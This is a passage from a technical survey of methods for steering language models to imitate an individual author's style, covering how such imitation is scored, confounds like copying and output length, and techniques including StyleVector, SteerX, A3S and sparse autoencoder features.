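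The results of Wang and colleagues show how misleading a raw score can be. Their classifier counted an output as a success if the true author was among the five likeliest candidates. They gave GPT-4o a summary of a real text and asked it to write the text, with or without five exemplars by the same author. The last column applies the formula above to their figures:

| Genre | No exemplars | Five exemplars | Real texts | Share of the range |
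|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83.9% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 25% |
| Emails | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% | 61% |
| Blog posts | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% | 28% |
| Forum posts | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% | 12% |

Relative to the available range, the exemplars helped GPT-4o imitate bloggers about as much as journalists. Its raw scores are more than twice as high for journalists, but journalists tend to have their own beats, and the summary alone was nearly enough to identify them. The gain was largest for emails, though the exemplars may also have supplied greetings and sign-offs, which are easy to reuse and reveal a lot about the sender.

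Scores can fall outside the two reference values. Few-shot prompting scored below the content-only value in the experiments by Popp and colleagues, and a caricature that exaggerated an author's habits might score above the ceiling. The distance between the values also reflects more than the author's style. A real abstract can contain content that the outline left out, and the default-style abstracts differ from the real ones partly because a model wrote them, regardless of the author.

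This last difference may be large. Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. For four of the models, the average distance between the generated review and that person's reviews was between 0.44 and 0.49, well above the 0.371 between two unrelated people. A method that only removed the usual habits of machine prose could therefore bring the output closer to every human author. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no control for such a general shift. One such control would be to give the model another author's examples, keep the outline the same and check whether the score for the original author still rose.

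In Popp and colleagues' test with another author's papers, the adapter imitated the target author, but the classifier attributed only 0.3 percent of the abstracts to that author. They say they cannot tell whether the classifier fails to recognize an author on an unfamiliar subject or the model fails to carry the author's style over to one. Testing the classifier on real abstracts by authors who had changed fields would help, because if it failed on those too, the problem would not be the imitations.

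### Copying

An output identical to the exemplar would get a perfect score from every style embedding but be useless. Partial copying also inflates the score. The table gives results from Tran and colleagues for rewriting Reddit posts in another user's style. They prompted and steered a small Llama model. TinyStyler is a separate model trained to rewrite text to fit a given style embedding.

| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Overlap with exemplar (ROUGE-L) | Length relative to source |
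|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar in the prompt | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.591 | 23.45 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.068 | 4.40 |
| Steering | 0.656 | 0.676 | 0.039 | 0.88 |

ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The simple prompt's outputs averaged 23 times the length of the post they were meant to rewrite and had little of its meaning. The model had apparently reproduced large parts of the exemplar, which consisted of many posts by the target user joined together. Even so, the simple prompt easily scored best on LUAR.

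Larger models copy too. Gupta and Ishihara found that 32.5 percent of the reviews by Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell within the same-author cutoff of 0.265, while no other model exceeded 2.5 percent. They then checked each generated review for phrases from the examples, dividing the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number that occur in either. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the model wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". These sentences share five of ten three-word sequences, for a score of 0.5.

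For each author, Gupta and Ishihara recorded the highest score between any two sentences. For Gemini 3 Pro, these maximums averaged 0.90 to 0.92, depending on the prompt. The model repeated 743 sentences exactly with a simple prompt and 690 with a prompt that told it not to copy. Its apparent lead in imitating style therefore came largely from reusing sentences.

Real reviews by the same person also overlap, so the right amount of overlap is more than zero. When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each person's reviews with the other half, the maximums averaged 0.33, and 58 sentences matched exactly. People reuse favorite phrases on new subjects. GPT 5.2, at about 0.15, repeated the reviewers' phrases much less than the reviewers did. A very low overlap, such as the 0.039 for steering, rules out large-scale copying, but a good imitation might repeat the author a little more.

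### Length, garbled text and shared encoders

A longer text gives an encoder more evidence of style, so a system can score higher by writing more. TinyStyler's rewrites of Reddit posts were over four times as long as the originals, which makes its style scores hard to compare with those of steering. Gupta and Ishihara cut every generated review to about 700 words, the length of the human ones, ending at a complete sentence. This removes the advantage of length, but if a system has padded its text with invented detail, evaluators also have to check the meaning.

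Choosing exemplars of the right length can improve one measure of how well an output matches while worsening another, so reporting only one measure can mislead. Wang and colleagues tried giving models exemplars about as long as the text the models had to write. On Reddit, the share of outputs that an AI detector classified as human rose from 10.9 to 51.5 percent, but the share that matched the author's profile of word and punctuation features fell from 71.8 to 56.6 percent.

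Steering too strongly can also raise a style score while ruining the text. When Tran and colleagues raised the steering coefficient from 0.5 to 0.9 on their development data, the LUAR score rose from 0.247 to 0.375, but similarity in meaning to the source fell from 0.761 to 0.296. The score from a second encoder, StyleCAV, also fell, from 0.409 to 0.311, so checking it would have given some warning. Their published examples include a rewrite that begins "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL". The exemplar did contain shouting in capitals, but a reader who knew that user would be unlikely to mistake this for the user's own writing.

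Using the same encoder to build a system and to score it can also inflate the score, because a system trained to score well on an encoder learns to exploit its errors. TinyStyler generates text from embeddings trained in the same way as StyleCAV, and its developers also used such embeddings to select its training examples. In the Reddit comparison above, it clearly beats steering on StyleCAV but trails slightly on LUAR. Tran and colleagues accordingly warn that StyleCAV may favor it. Popp and colleagues reduced this problem by using one encoder, STAR, to turn exemplars into interventions and training a different one for the classifier. Choosing the layer or the steering coefficient by a style score creates a milder form of the problem, so the final comparison should use a measure that wasn't used to make those choices.

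### How well models and people recognize a style

Language models are sensitive to differences in style. In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) gave four models texts by several authors and asked them to find where the style changed between sentences. Without training for the task, the models outperformed the baselines suggested by PAN, an authorship analysis competition. But a model can notice that two sentences differ without knowing how a particular person writes.

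A judge's accuracy at this task depends on how it is asked. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a judge that saw an author's texts and rated one candidate at a time, from 1 to 5, for similarity of style. Its accuracy was 55.0 percent on the CMCC dataset and 20.0 percent on CCAT, mainly because most candidates got the same rating and counted as ties. This was the least accurate of the approaches tried, which is a good reason to have the judge choose between two candidates instead. Three human annotators who judged 100 samples from CMCC were less accurate than GPT-4o in its best setup.

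Annotators also disagree with one another about style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) gives agreement ratios of 0.779 for preferences about content, 0.641 for style and 0.400 for how useful the text would be to someone editing it. If the annotators were choosing between two texts, guessing would give a ratio of 0.5, so the agreement on style would be modest.

The same paper tested automatic metrics on pairs of texts that one model had written for the same request, one with a style sample and one without. The metrics did worse on these pairs than on texts with different content, and for emails and Reddit posts they barely beat random guessing. Someone adjusting a steering vector has to make the same kind of comparison. The steered and unsteered outputs come from the same model and have the same content, so most of the easy clues are missing.

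There is similar disagreement about fiction. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), annotators agreed with one another less on a story's genre, tone and style than on more basic matters, such as whether it was complete. On those three qualities, the language-model judge agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with one another. But the researchers compared the model with the annotators' combined judgment, which smooths out individual quirks, so the higher agreement does not mean that the model is a better reader.

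Tran and colleagues asked people and GPT-4.1 to compare steered rewrites with TinyStyler's, without saying which system produced which. On Reddit posts, excluding ties, people preferred steering in 61.6 percent of judgments and GPT-4.1 did in 71.2 percent. It is reassuring that both favored steering overall, but they may still have disagreed about individual posts. People judged 70 items, chosen to be short and quick to read, while GPT-4.1 judged all 3,600. The annotators, recruited through Prolific, knew the target users only from the exemplars, so they may have missed things that someone who had read a writer for years would notice.

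A judge also has to assess resemblance to the examples rather than quality. When Popp and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which of two abstracts was better, it preferred the model's default version to the author's own abstract 97.9 percent of the time. They use the figure only to compare methods, since the judge tends to favor machine-written text. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a model may be biased toward its own outputs. A safer choice is a judge from a different model family that is told to consider resemblance and ignore quality, but it still needs testing on texts whose authors are known.

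### A protocol for example-defined targets

The following procedure combines these checks, using an author's style as the target. It also works for a behavior, such as a way of handling awkward questions, if examples of a different behavior replace the other author's texts.

1. Divide the exemplars before computing anything, and reserve some of them for scoring. If possible, the reserved texts should cover different subjects from those used for steering. Score the reserved texts first, along with texts by other people. This gives the ceiling. If the instrument cannot tell the author's real texts from other people's, it cannot judge an imitation either.

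2. Write an outline for each test text and have the model write from it with and without steering. The unsteered outputs give the content-only score. Cut all texts to a similar length before scoring them, and check that the steered outputs still follow the outline.

3. Repeat the steering with exemplars by another author in the same genre, using the same outlines. Score these outputs against the original author. Any gain over the content-only score that also appears here is not specific to that author.

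4. Measure how much wording the outputs share with the exemplars used for steering, and compare this with how much the author's own texts share with one another. Examine any output that is far above the author's usual level, and calculate the style score again without the copies.

5. Show judges several reserved exemplars and two outputs from the same outline, without saying which system wrote which. Let them declare a tie. Put the outputs in random order for people, and show each pair in both orders to a language-model judge, since the order can affect its choice. Mix in some pairs in which one text is really by the author, to find out whether the judges can recognize the style at all.

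The blind comparison needs many judgments to give a precise result. With 20 choices split evenly between two systems, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 22 percentage points on either side of 50 percent. Tran and colleagues collected 185 judgments that were not ties, and their interval still ran from 53.3 to 69.7 percent. Someone with only three sample emails can reserve almost none for testing, so a comparison by people who know the sender may be the only useful check.

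As an example of using the controls together, suppose a steering vector scores 42 percent on the classifier of Popp and colleagues, which has a content-only score of 31 and a ceiling of 53. This looks like half of the possible improvement. But if a vector made from another author's exemplars scores 40, nine of the 11 points come from something the two vectors share, perhaps just less machine-like prose. If the other author's vector scores 31 and the outputs contain little copied text, the whole gain depends on having the right author's exemplars. Even then, the original vector could be adding the author's favorite subjects to every text, which would raise the classifier score but which a careful reader would probably notice.

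## Steering toward an individual author's style

To compute a direction for an author's style, researchers have to compare the author's texts with other texts, and their methods differ mainly in which texts they choose. Early work compared one style with several others. Later work has a language model write neutral answers to requests the author once answered, or reverse one aspect of the author's texts at a time. These methods usually raise style scores at least slightly. It is less clear how much of the gain is specific to the author. Most of the comparison texts are machine-written, so the direction may simply point toward human writing.

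### Other styles or neutral answers as the comparison

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen and colleagues (2024) computed a vector for a target style by subtracting the average activation on all the other styles in a fixed set from the average activation on the target style. This method suits broad distinctions, such as modern versus old English, but a columnist's style doesn't belong to such a set. Comparing her with other columnists would leave her topics in the vector as well as her style.

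Popp and colleagues tried this contrast on scientific authors and also tried one with neutral abstracts of the same papers. At the best layers they tested, style accuracy was 36.0 percent with the neutral abstracts and 34.0 percent with other authors' writing, a difference of about four of the 203 validation abstracts.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already used neutral texts on the same subject successfully in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. Their method, StyleVector, starts with requests and a user's past responses to them, such as news articles and the headlines the user wrote. GPT-3.5 answers the same requests without any information about the user. Llama-2-7B-Chat then reads each request twice, once followed by the user's response and once by the neutral one. The style vector is the average difference between the two responses' activations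 at the last token. It takes about 0.01 megabytes, compared with 17 for a LoRA adapter trained on one user's texts.

Zhang and colleagues measured the ROUGE-L overlap between each output and the text the user really wrote for that request. For the two rival methods, the table gives the better of the two versions they tried:

| Task | No personalization | Past texts in the prompt | Adapter for each user | Style vector |
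|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |

The vector scored highest on every task, but its lead over no personalization ranged from 26 percent for scholarly titles to 0.2 percent for scientific abstracts. Overlap with the real text is also a poor measure of style. An answer in the user's voice would score low if it made different points, and a vector could score well just by pushing the model toward the usual length and format of a title.

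One user studied by Zhang and colleagues wrote headlines about child safety, often with a colon and phrases such as "tips for". The steered model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When Zhang and colleagues had a GPT model rewrite the user's past headlines without colons and recomputed the vector, the new headline had no colon either. The vector therefore depends on the form of the exemplars. But these habits are easy to describe in an instruction, so the example is weak evidence about qualities that are hard to describe.

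Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's activations to distinguish each user's texts from the neutral ones. The average AUC was above 0.85 at every layer, meaning that, on average, a random text by the user scored higher than a random neutral one more than 85 percent of the time. They conclude that the model represents individual style throughout its layers. But a language model wrote all the neutral texts, so a classifier that recognized only machine prose, and nothing about the user, could have done equally well. Training classifiers to distinguish different users' texts from each other would have been a better test of whether the model represents individual style.

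### Keeping only what is typical of the user

A person's texts also contain boilerplate that anyone might have written. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove it before computing a direction. They take one past text at a time and use a small language model to estimate how probable each token is, with and without the user's other texts in the prompt:

Δₜ = log *p*(*h*ₜ | other texts, task) − log *p*(*h*ₜ | task),

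where *h*ₜ is the token at position *t*. They keep a token if Δₜ reaches a threshold, which was 1.0 for film reviews and 0.7 for Reddit posts. With natural logarithms, this means that the other texts make the token at least 2.7 times or twice as probable. If someone's other reviews raise the probability of "gem" from 1 to 3 percent, Δₜ is 1.1 and the word passes.

This removes boilerplate, but it doesn't separate style from subject matter. A columnist's other pieces on local politics would make "council" more probable too, so that word could pass as easily as a favorite adjective.

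The selected tokens make little sense on their own, so Qwen3-14B turns them into a short description of the user's habits. One description mentions star ratings and a balance between general impressions and specific details. Zhao and colleagues then use the descriptions in one of two ways. The first computes a style vector as in StyleVector, but mixes in the difference between the activations on the description and on the neutral answer. The description gets 60 percent of the weight for reviews and 90 percent for Reddit posts, so most of the direction comes from the description rather than the user's own writing. The second leaves the activations unchanged and amplifies the description's effect on the model's scores for possible next tokens.

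Every personalized model in these experiments had two of the user's past texts in its prompt, so the results measure what steering adds to exemplars. With both the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models, an ordinary style vector slightly raised the score for reviews and lowered it for Reddit posts on METEOR, a measure of word overlap that gives credit for synonyms. Using the SteerX version of the vector instead changed the METEOR score by between −0.4 and +2.3 percent. Exaggerating the next-token scores worked better, and adding SteerX to that method raised METEOR by 0.1 to 4.1 percent.

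Zhao and colleagues report average improvements of up to 58 percent over no personalization. Most of that comes from BLEU, another measure of overlap, which nearly tripled from 1.1 to 3.2 on a scale of 100. At that score, the output still shares few phrases with the user's text.

### One direction for each aspect of a style

Tran and colleagues argue that a single vector for a whole style lets its different aspects interfere with one another. Their method, Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S), needs only one exemplar, which can consist of several posts joined together. They consider seven aspects: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features such as capitals and emoji. For each aspect, the model rewrites the exemplar four times, reversing that aspect and keeping the meaning. The direction for aspect *d* is

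*s*(*d*) = *h*(exemplar) − average of *h*(rewrites with *d* reversed),

where *h* is the activation averaged over all the tokens of a text. If a rewrite changed only the tone, everything except the tone would cancel.

Models can single out some aspects of style when rewriting a text, but not others. GPT-4.1 rated 200 rewrites for each intended aspect, scoring how much the text had changed in six respects. The intended aspect changed the most in 98.5 percent of the vocabulary rewrites and 93.5 percent of the tone rewrites, but in only 50.5 percent of the figurative language rewrites and 25.5 percent of the structure rewrites. Reorganizing a text tends to change its sentences and tone as well.

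The final version of A3S uses only the four aspects that steered best on the development data: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. These steered best even though three of them had the least accurate rewrites. Perhaps those rewrites changed more than they should have, so they differed from the exemplar in more ways and their directions contained more of the whole style.

The next step merges the four directions. Simple averaging lets them cancel wherever they disagree, so Tran and colleagues adapt a method for merging model weights:

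*s* = Σ (*R*ₖ + *A*ₖ) *s*ₖ.

*R*ₖ weights each number in direction *k* by its share of the sum of absolute values at that position across all directions. If two directions have the values 0.9 and −0.3 there, their plain average is 0.3. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which give 0.675 − 0.075 = 0.6, so the smaller value cancels less of the larger one. *A*ₖ gives extra weight to a direction with high overall cosine similarity to the others.

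Finally, A3S searches for a steering coefficient for each input, since a strength that barely affects one text can ruin another. The search starts from the average coefficient for earlier inputs. It raises the coefficient in steps of 0.05 until the output breaks down, for example by repeating itself, and then goes back. If the starting value already fails, it lowers the coefficient until the output recovers. Among the values that work, it looks for the highest value of

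*J*(*α*) = *α* × length of the output / (1 + *P*),

where the penalty *P* grows as the model's predictions move away from the unsteered ones. Nothing in *J* compares the output with the exemplar. The search finds roughly the strongest steering that the model can tolerate, on the assumption that stronger steering brings the text closer to the author.

The search worked fairly well on the development data. A fixed coefficient of 0.6 gave a StyleCAV score of 0.385 and a score of 0.689 for similarity in meaning to the source. The search raised StyleCAV to 0.480 and kept the meaning score almost the same, at 0.694.

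These style scores are on a different scale from the test results, although Tran and colleagues give both the same label. Some of the development scores are negative, which is impossible on the rescaled measure they define for the test. The development scores appear to be plain cosine similarities. If so, 0.480 would be 0.740 on the test scale, and every difference would be half as large.

### Shared and conflicting directions

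Before they were merged, the aspect directions all pointed in broadly similar ways. Tran and colleagues removed the directions' shared component, the first principal component, and compared the remainders. In 60 percent of pairs, the remainders had negative cosine similarity. Perspective and structure, for example, pointed away from syntax and vocabulary. The remainders averaged 63 percent of the length of the original directions. Tran and colleagues conclude that an author's style has a component shared by all aspects and a correction for each aspect, and that these corrections conflict.

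The way the directions are built partly explains both findings. Each direction is made by subtracting a rewrite by the same model from the same exemplar, so all of them will contain the differences between the exemplar and that model's prose. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component could partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites.

Some of the conflict comes from removing the part that the vectors share. For example, the directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) largely agree, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing their common part, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which are exact opposites. With six aspects, the remainders need not be exact opposites, but they still tend to point against one another. The 60 percent figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the aspects of a style conflict.

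The steering experiments are more convincing. Tran and colleagues steered with the shared component plus *λ* times the merged remainders. StyleCAV was 0.267 with the shared component alone (*λ* = 0), rose to 0.339 when they added the remainders at normal strength, and fell to 0.153 when they reversed the remainders. The remainders must therefore contain something that StyleCAV associates with the target author, although steering with them alone gave negative scores.

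Merging the aspects adds little to what a single aspect can achieve. On StyleCAV, merging all four gave a development score of 0.485, compared with 0.463 for the best single aspect, figurative language. A plain average of the four scored 0.442, lower than figurative language alone. On LUAR, four ways of merging scored between 0.297 and 0.307, and the perspective direction alone scored 0.297.

### How much the aspects help

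Tran and colleagues compared A3S with three prompting methods that first have the model describe the exemplar's style in words and then rewrite the source text to match. One of these methods uses the same aspects as A3S. The table gives the highest score that any of the three reached, on the test scale:

| Texts | Model | LUAR, best description | LUAR, A3S | StyleCAV, best description | StyleCAV, A3S |
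|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Llama 3B | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.583 | 0.676 |
| Reddit posts | Qwen 4B | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.533 | 0.678 |
| Tweets | Llama 3B | 0.702 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.763 |
| Tweets | Qwen 4B | 0.741 | 0.742 | 0.434 | 0.756 |
| Longer texts | Llama 3B | 0.624 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.640 |
| Longer texts | Qwen 4B | 0.652 | 0.674 | 0.612 | 0.715 |

The lead on LUAR is between 0.001 and 0.039. On StyleCAV it is usually around 0.1 and once more than 0.3, but it is almost zero for Llama on longer texts. For comparison, Gupta and Ishihara measured LUAR distances between real reviews, and on this scale their same-author pairs score about 0.09 higher than different-author pairs. Their reviews were much longer than tweets, so this is only a rough guide. The results also lack a score for real texts by the target authors, which would show how much the scores could still improve.

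The descriptions were rather thin. In the method that shares A3S's aspects, the model analyzes the exemplar, reduces its analysis to a list of adjectives, and rewrites the source to be "more" of each. Having the model reason at length before answering lowered StyleCAV for all three prompting methods. But a page of specific instructions with quoted examples might well do better than a list of adjectives.

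The best way to measure what the aspects contribute is to compare A3S with a single vector computed from neutral rewrites, as in StyleVector. With Llama, A3S had a StyleCAV score of 0.676 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.552 for the single vector, and 0.763 on tweets, compared with 0.567. With Qwen, a slightly larger model, the single vector did nearly as well as A3S with much less preparation, scoring 0.655 to A3S's 0.678 on Reddit posts and 0.737 to its 0.756 on tweets.

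Human readers compared A3S only with TinyStyler, and preferred A3S in 114 of 185 judgments that weren't ties. They judged Reddit posts from the dataset that TinyStyler's developers had used to train it, so the choice of data didn't favor A3S. GPT-4.1 preferred A3S more often on the other test sets, including 93.9 percent of the time on longer texts. But TinyStyler's outputs for those longer texts were only about a third as long as the sources, which probably made them easy to reject. These judgments don't show whether readers would notice a difference between A3S and a single vector or a good description.

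Some published outputs look more like caricature than imitation. One source text argues that Rooney isn't for sale because his manager, Mourinho, still values him. A3S rewrote it as "you're assuming roonee is on the market lol no u r soooo wrong lol". The exemplar does contain "lol" and loose punctuation, but the rewrite drops the point about Mourinho and misspells Rooney's name, which the source spelled correctly.

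### Predicting an intervention from three abstracts

Popp and colleagues wanted a method that works for a new author with only three examples and no further training. They used abstracts of AI papers from 2022 or earlier, too early for a modern chatbot to have written them. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote its abstracts from outlines of the papers.

In their manual steering, the model writes a neutral abstract for each of the three exemplars, and the steering vector is the average difference between the real and neutral abstracts. This method requires an outline of each exemplar's paper, which a user may not have, so they also trained a network to predict a vector directly. A frozen encoder turns the three exemplars into a summary of the author, and the network converts this summary into a vector for each layer. During training, they adjusted the network so that the steered model assigned a higher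 probability to the author's real abstract.

A steering vector adds the same numbers at every token, whatever the model is writing. To avoid this limitation, Popp and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to predict a LoRA adapter from the same summary of the author. The adapter adds *BAx* to an activation *x*, so its effect depends on the text so far.

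The strongest comparison was an ordinary LoRA adapter, shared by all authors and trained to use the three exemplars in the prompt. The table shows each style accuracy as a share of the range between the content-only score and the ceiling, calculated from whole numbers of abstracts. "Quality" is how often a language-model judge preferred the output to the author's real abstract. The model and classifier were trained on other abstracts by the 203 known authors, but on none by the 328 new ones.

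| Method | Known: accuracy | Known: share | Known: quality | New: accuracy | New: share | New: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 31.0% | 0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 0% | 97.4% |
| Few-shot prompting | 28.1% | −13% | 91.5% | 18.3% | −25% | 90.2% |
| Manual steering | 34.5% | 16% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 18% | 95.1% |
| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 18% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 30% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapter | 36.5% | 24% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 46% | 95.5% |
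| Shared adapter with exemplars | 49.8% | 84% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 79% | 39.0% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | 100% | – | 41.5% | 100% | – |

The shared adapter covers most of the range, but Popp and colleagues found disfluent passages and frequent repetition in its output. Because it reads the exemplars, it can also copy their phrasing, which the predicted adapter cannot. The predicted adapter keeps most of the text quality and covers about a quarter of the range for known authors and almost half for new ones. The range is narrower for new authors, so the larger fraction doesn't mean it imitates them better.

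For known authors, the gains from steering are small enough that they could be partly luck. The predicted adapter beats using no exemplars by 5.5 percentage points, or 11 abstracts. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points. For new authors, the lead is 8.5 points with a standard error of about 3.5, which is stronger evidence. Comparing the methods abstract by abstract would give a more precise answer in both cases.

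The results also depend heavily on which layers are steered. Manual steering works at layers 18 to 20, but applying it at all 36 layers reduced style accuracy on validation data to 2.5 percent. Each vector was about a third as long as the activation it changed, so the changes probably built up from layer to layer. The predicted vectors worked at all 36 layers, presumably because the network had learned how strongly to steer each one. When Popp and colleagues restricted them to layers 18 to 20, accuracy was almost the same, at 34.0 percent, and the quality preference rose from 89.6 to 97.5 percent.

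The paper is a preprint, and its method section still has unfilled placeholders, including for the range of steering coefficients tried and the exact point in each layer where the vector is added. Anyone repeating the manual steering would have to guess these details.

### Toward the author or toward human writing

The possibility of a general shift toward human writing, for which Popp and colleagues had no control, also applies to StyleVector and A3S, because both subtract activations on machine-written text. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, one for how human the prose sounds and one for an individual habit, and that three authors had these vectors:

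| Author | Original vector | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.9, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| Second | (0.9, −0.1) | (0, −0.1) |
| Third | (0.9, −0.2) | (0, −0.2) |

Steering with any of the original vectors would mostly make the text sound more human. If this shift raises the style score, all three vectors will seem to work, even on the wrong author. Subtracting their average, (0.9, 0), leaves only what distinguishes the authors. This combines the two kinds of comparison, since comparing with neutral texts removes the topic and comparing with other authors removes the general shift. However, the resulting vectors may distinguish the authors better but imitate each of them less well, because a convincing imitation also has to sound human.

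The same possibility may explain why the manual and predicted vectors scored alike despite being nearly perpendicular. Compared with using no exemplars, manual steering gained only seven abstracts, and the predicted vectors gained eight. Perhaps neither captures much of the author, and each makes the prose less machine-like in a different way. The predicted vectors also spread their length over the 2,560 numbers about as evenly as random noise would, while the manual ones concentrate it in fewer of them.

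Popp and colleagues suggest computing two vectors from different abstracts by the same author and checking whether they are more alike than vectors from different authors. If they are not, the vectors contain little that is specific to the author. Greater similarity would still not be conclusive, because it could come from shared topics rather than style.

### Exemplars in the prompts of larger models

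The two most detailed steering studies, by Tran and colleagues and by Popp and colleagues, used models with three or four billion parameters. Few-shot prompting failed for Popp and colleagues' model, but larger models may make better use of examples. If they can imitate an author from a few texts in the prompt, there is less reason to steer them.

Wang and colleagues found that exemplars do help larger models, but unevenly. With five exemplars, the share of GPT-4o's outputs that their verification model attributed to the right person rose from 93.1 to 95.3 percent for news articles, from 85.0 to 96.2 percent for emails, and from 56.7 to 63.7 percent for forum posts. The share for blog posts more than doubled, but only to the 19.4 percent mentioned earlier.

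Wang and colleagues found that increasing the number of exemplars from two to ten made little difference on any of their measures. Choosing exemplars on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse. For emails, the classifier ranked the true author among its top five candidates for only 36.0 percent of outputs, down from 69.3 percent. They suspect that such a narrow selection shows too little of the author's range.

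Tests with *authorship verification* methods from forensic linguistics had similar results. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o imitated a person's style from genuine samples in the prompt, and the verification systems did not consistently accept the passages as that person's work. However, Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more determined attacks, using open models, succeeded against a verification system up to 78 percent of the time. Such an attack only has to exploit the system's errors, so its output need not sound like the author to a reader.

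Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, could imitate individual reviewers. They made the task easier by choosing 100 reviewers whose style was especially consistent. Most of the models still struggled, and Gemini 3 Pro did better largely by copying. For most models, the style embeddings of the generated reviews were largely separate from those of the human reviews. Each model also had its own habits, which a trained classifier could use to identify the source of a text.

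The best predictor of success was how consistent a reviewer's exemplars were with one another. How distinctive the reviewer was did not reliably predict success across models.

Models can adapt to an author's exemplars without closely matching the author's style. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested four personalization methods on 50 authors, using models from two families. LUAR comparisons between outputs identified those meant for the same author with an AUC of 0.918. Comparisons between the outputs and the authors' real texts had an AUC of only 0.632, where 0.5 is chance. The models evidently wrote differently for each author, but mostly stayed within their own range of styles.

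The outputs for different authors differ too much to come from a general shift toward human writing, so the model must be using something specific to the exemplars, though that may be only their subject matter or a few conspicuous habits. A steering vector could in principle capture what the prompt misses, but Tran and colleagues and Popp and colleagues compare steering only with prompting the same small models. In the closest comparison with a frontier model, which Popp and colleagues cite, Horvitz and colleagues found in 2024 that TinyStyler, a model with 800 million parameters, imitated particular users from a few examples better than GPT-4 did.

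## Steering with features found by sparse autoencoders

A steering vector computed from exemplars adds every trait that distinguishes them from the comparison texts, and the user can't remove one trait without first finding it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to split such a vector into a few directions, called SAE features, from its learned dictionary of thousands or millions. If a columnist's texts activated separate features for irony, long sentences and local politics, a user could strengthen the first two without strengthening the politics.

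### Training an SAE

For an activation *x*, the SAE's encoder computes a value *f*ᵢ for every feature in the dictionary, and its decoder uses these values to rebuild the activation:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the directions along with *W*, *b* and *c* to minimize

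*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The squared difference between *x* and *x̂* is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the feature values and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest values.

The penalty may make subtle styles harder to capture. If the feature directions were perpendicular, minimizing *L* would reduce each component of the activation by *λ*/2 and set any smaller component to zero. A trait that affects every word slightly could then be missing from the feature values, even though a reader would notice it over a whole page. Real feature directions overlap, so this is only a rough guide.

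Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, but about 65 percent of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. No feature captures the remaining variance, which could be up to 35 percent, so searching the features won't find any part of a style that lies there.

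### Two ways to steer with a feature

Clamping sets a feature's value to a fixed number, usually a multiple of the highest value it reaches on ordinary text. The alternative is to add the feature's direction to the activation, as with any steering vector:

*x*′ = *x* + *αm**d*ᵢ,

where *m* is a typical scale, such as the feature's highest value, and *α* is the steering coefficient.

Suppose a feature's highest value is 10 and the user steers at five times that value. Adding the feature's direction moves the activation by 50 at every token. Clamping the feature to 50 moves the activation by 50 where the feature is inactive, but by only 42 where its value is 8. Clamping to zero removes the feature, and researchers also clamp features to negative values, which the encoder never produces.

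Some methods change the feature's value, decode all the feature values, and replace the original activation with the result. This discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding the feature's direction to the original activation keeps that part, which is safer if it might contain some of the style.

### Features that nobody named in advance

An SAE learns its features without labels. A person or a language model labels them afterward, usually by reading the texts that activate a feature most. This order is attractive for targets that are hard to describe, because a feature can steer the model even if nobody has a good word for it.

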